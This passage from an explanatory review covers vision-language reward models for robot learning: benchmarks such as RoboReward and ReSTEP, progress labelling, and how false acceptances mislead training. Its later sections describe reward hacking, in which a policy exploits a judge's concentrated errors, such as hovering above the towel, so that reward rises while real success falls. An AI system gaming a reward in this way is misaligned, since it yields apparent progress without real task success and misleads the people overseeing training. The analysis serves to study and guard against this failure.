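- They pair a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
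- They pair videos of two different tasks and give the instruction for one of them.
- They pair a demonstration with a partly reversed copy of itself.

The model receives eight frames from every video, so it can't use length as a clue to quality. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model can score a single video without a second attempt by the robot to compare it with.

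In its developers' tests, Robometer ranked attempts 14% better than earlier reward models and was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. The preference loss helped even when all the training videos were demonstrations. But on Chen and colleagues' recordings, Robometer's scores matched the order of frames less well than those from TOPReward, which used Qwen3-VL-8B without further training (0.86 against 0.94). That test used only recordings of successful attempts, so it could not measure what Robometer learned from failures.

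A comparison teaches the model which attempt was better, but not by how much or when the worse one went wrong. A robot that never moved and a robot that dropped the shirt at the last fold are both ranked below the demonstration. Some of the data includes partial scores, which can distinguish these two failures.

### The change between two moments

A reward model can also compare two moments of the same attempt and predict how much closer to the goal the robot came between them. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulators and videos of people. If a folded sleeve comes loose, the predicted change in progress can be negative, even late in the attempt.

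Errors accumulate when the software adds up the estimated changes to get total progress. If each of 100 comparisons during a task is too high by 0.01, the total is too high by 1, which is the whole length of the task. Random errors partly cancel, but with a standard deviation of 0.05 per comparison, the total still has a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing nearby moments can also miss dependencies between distant steps, according to Zhang and colleagues' survey.

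Robo-Dopamine also compares the current state with an image of the goal. According to Liang and colleagues, it needs this image as well as the instruction, and some fine-tuning for each new task. Its reward shaping is designed to leave the best policy unchanged, but this does not protect against errors in judging whether the task was finished.

### Work that the robot undoes

Suppose a robot grasps a bottle at frame 40 of a 100-frame recording, drops it at frame 50 and grasps it again at frame 70. If progress is labeled by elapsed time, frame 60, when the gripper is empty, gets 0.6, while frame 40, when it holds the bottle, gets 0.4. A model trained on many such recordings learns to score dropping an object as progress.

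*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by subtasks instead of elapsed time. A large VLM divides each recording into subtasks, and each subtask's share of the total progress depends on its length relative to the average. *ProcVLM* limits this ratio to between 0.75 and 1.25. If four subtasks take 10, 10, 20 and 60 seconds, the last one counts for 35% of the progress instead of 60%. Within a subtask, progress follows how much the image changes, so waiting adds almost none. The trained model first lists the remaining actions and then predicts the progress score.

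This handles pauses well, but image change is only a stand-in for progress. It is never negative, so the label can't fall under this formula. Dropping an object changes the image a lot, so it counts as progress within its subtask.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset for testing reward models on mistakes and recoveries. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot turning parcels to show their labels and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the exact frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The progress labels built from these marks fall during a mistake, at most as fast as they were rising before it, and then rise again. If progress is at 0.5 and rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame mistake lowers it to 0.3, whereas a label based on elapsed time would rise to 0.7.

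REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. It then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, though the estimate can still fall after a mistake. It doesn't average the levels because, if a scene is equally likely to belong to a stage at 0.2 or one at 0.8, the average of 0.5 matches neither. REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that also learns from labelled stages.

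ReSTEP's bottle recordings include 400 marked mistakes totaling about 12 minutes, but its parcel recordings have only 18, totaling 15 seconds. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark can test whether a model detects a setback, but not whether it rates a failed attempt as complete.

### RoboReward's test of 22 models

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward to measure this kind of final verdict. Most public robot data consists of successes, so they turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off early without changing the instruction.

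Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the new instructions and rejected examples whose scores did not fit. The researchers added real attempts from RoboArena, which evaluators there had scored by hand. They used 45,072 examples to train two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and set aside 2,831 test episodes that a person had checked. They then tested 22 VLMs. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of them.

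| Model | Whole test | RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, which RoboReward 8B started from | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. An error of 0.665 is clearly better, but very different mistakes could produce it. The model could be off by one point in two thirds of cases, or it could give a 5 instead of a 1 to one attempt in six.

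GPT-5 mini's second place should be treated with caution because the model helped make and filter the examples, and the people who checked them could see its reasoning. It did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B on the RoboArena attempts.

The artificial failures have a similar limit. Training the 4-billion-parameter model without them raised its error on the whole test from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on the RoboArena attempts stayed about the same (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures give the model the broad coverage it needs, but the result is also consistent with the failures mostly teaching it to recognise other artificial failures. Accuracy also varied a lot between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot that reaches for and unfolds towels, which suggests it may judge laundry tasks poorly.

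These scores date from January 2026, and the general-purpose models tested date from 2025. Google released Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in July 2026, so the result for version 1.5 may not reflect its current model. Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that newer general-purpose models have not removed the need for specialised training. On recordings from familiar datasets, agreement between model scores and frame order was 0.52 for GPT-5.4, 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.81 for ProcVLM. ProcVLM had the advantage of training on labels of the same kind.

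### From test scores to trained robots

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. On three simulated tasks, they ran reinforcement learning with reward models saved at different points in their training. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the policy's final performance was 0.83.

A real robot arm then practised two tasks that were not in the reward models' training data. It practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, with DSRL choosing the starting noise of a diffusion policy.

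| Source of reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so chance could explain why RoboReward did worse than the human rewards. Its improvement over the starting policy is too large to be due to chance, which is good evidence that a VLM can supply a useful reward for short tasks on a real robot.

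Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's mistakes help explain its results. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the missed handle, its description had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual sequence of events from partial evidence.

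### When most attempts fail

The harm from wrong verdicts depends on how often the policy succeeds. Let $s$ be the policy's success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the reward model accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. Among all rewarded attempts, the share that actually failed is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,f}{(1-s)\,f + s\,a}$$

If a reward model accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the model accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures.

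| Success rate of the policy | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among rewarded attempts | 92% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The same reward model therefore does little harm when refining a policy that already succeeds often, but its rewards are badly misleading for a policy that mostly fails. If a policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, the reward model can accept only about 1.1% of the failures if they are to make up no more than 10% of rewarded attempts. This is why VLAW required high confidence before counting an imagined attempt as a success.

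The effect is worst for methods that imitate every accepted attempt, but it also harms GRPO. When all 8 attempts in a group fail, this reward model accepts at least one of them 57% of the time, and GRPO then usually reinforces the robot's actions in the accepted attempts.

If the mistakes were purely random, training would still tend to increase true success, but more slowly and noisily. The average reward would be $f + (a - f)\,s$, or $0.1 + 0.8s$ in this example, which rises with true success. A VLM's mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because similar videos tend to receive similar scores.

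### Rising reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether the task was complete, and this judgment was the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task.

Other results in the paper suggest why. The researchers cut successful demonstrations of this task into clips ending at different moments. With the original instruction, the VLM accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips but only 0.6% of the finished ones, so it rewarded unfinished states more often than success.

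Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the VLM's weights alone. It takes three demonstrations, or ten for a real robot, and cuts each into clips labelled finished or unfinished. A second VLM receives the current instruction and some clips that the first one misjudged, and writes a new instruction. The software keeps the new version if it raises

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

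The small weight makes avoiding false successes far more important than recognising true ones. The search can therefore settle on an instruction that leads the VLM to reject everything, which scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To guard against this, the researchers run the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each, and keep the best result.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
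|---|---|---|
| Placing a can | 26.1%, then 0% | 100%, then 68.8% |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3%, then 0% | 0.6%, then 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut | 1.4%, then 0% | 33.3%, then 6.7% |

In the main tests, the VLM judged each attempt once, at the end. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% on four tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, and sometimes came close to the results of training with the true reward. It also beat the original instruction on the square nut task, even though the VLM now failed to recognize most clips of the completed task. A policy can apparently learn from rare rewards if they are reliable. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that of a policy trained on measured success.

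Some of the new instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red, which apparently matches how the VLM interprets the image. Another, for closing a box, also requires the robot to lift the box off the table, so a policy that only closed the box should earn no reward. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may overfit the few demonstrations and work less well if the scene changes. The unfinished clips come from attempts that later succeeded, so a VLM that rejects all of them may still accept some failures that a learning policy produces.

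### Accuracy before training and safety during it

Lee and colleagues argue that better scores on their benchmark are a meaningful sign of real usefulness. Their own experiments support this, but the correlation of 0.83 comes from versions of one type of model on three tasks. RoboReward 8B led that benchmark, yet when it served as a baseline in the MetaWorld tests, policies trained on its scores solved none of the four tasks, while those trained with the plain VLM and GVL had some successes. The simulated images may have been too unfamiliar to RoboReward, which had trained on videos of real robots, but its benchmark rank would not have helped a developer anticipate the failure.

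Average accuracy can mislead even when the scene stays the same. Suppose a policy puts the monkey on the towel in 10% of attempts, holds it above the towel in 9%, and fails in some other way in 81%. The reward model accepts 90% of the successes, all of the hovering attempts and none of the other failures. It therefore accepts 10% of failures overall, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the policy repeatedly imitates the accepted attempts, and assume as an idealisation that each kind of attempt becomes more or less common according to how often it is accepted.

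| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted by the reward model | 18% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Attempts that really succeed | 10% | 50% | 40% | 28% | 12% |

The first round appears to bring a large improvement, and part of it is real. After that, the reward keeps rising while success falls, because the robot gets slightly more reward by hovering. A test on the original policy's attempts would have shown an error rate of 10% in either direction, but not whether the errors were scattered or concentrated in one behaviour. The policy can exploit only concentrated errors. The learned reward described earlier, which led a policy to open the wrong drawer, was a milder case in which true success also rose.

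A stricter threshold would not help if the model is fully confident about the hovering attempts. More demonstrations might not help either, since someone demonstrating the task would rarely stop with the monkey in mid-air. A more informative test is to train a policy on the reward model and measure the policy's success separately, as Gumbsch and colleagues did in simulation.

On a real robot, people can check the reward model by watching a sample of the attempts it accepted. If they find no failures among 50, they can be reasonably sure that fewer than about 7% of the accepted attempts are failures, by the same calculation as for EXPO-FT's thirty successes. This bound holds only for the policy that produced the sample. More training may produce a policy that exploits a different mistake in the reward model, so people would have to check a new sample.
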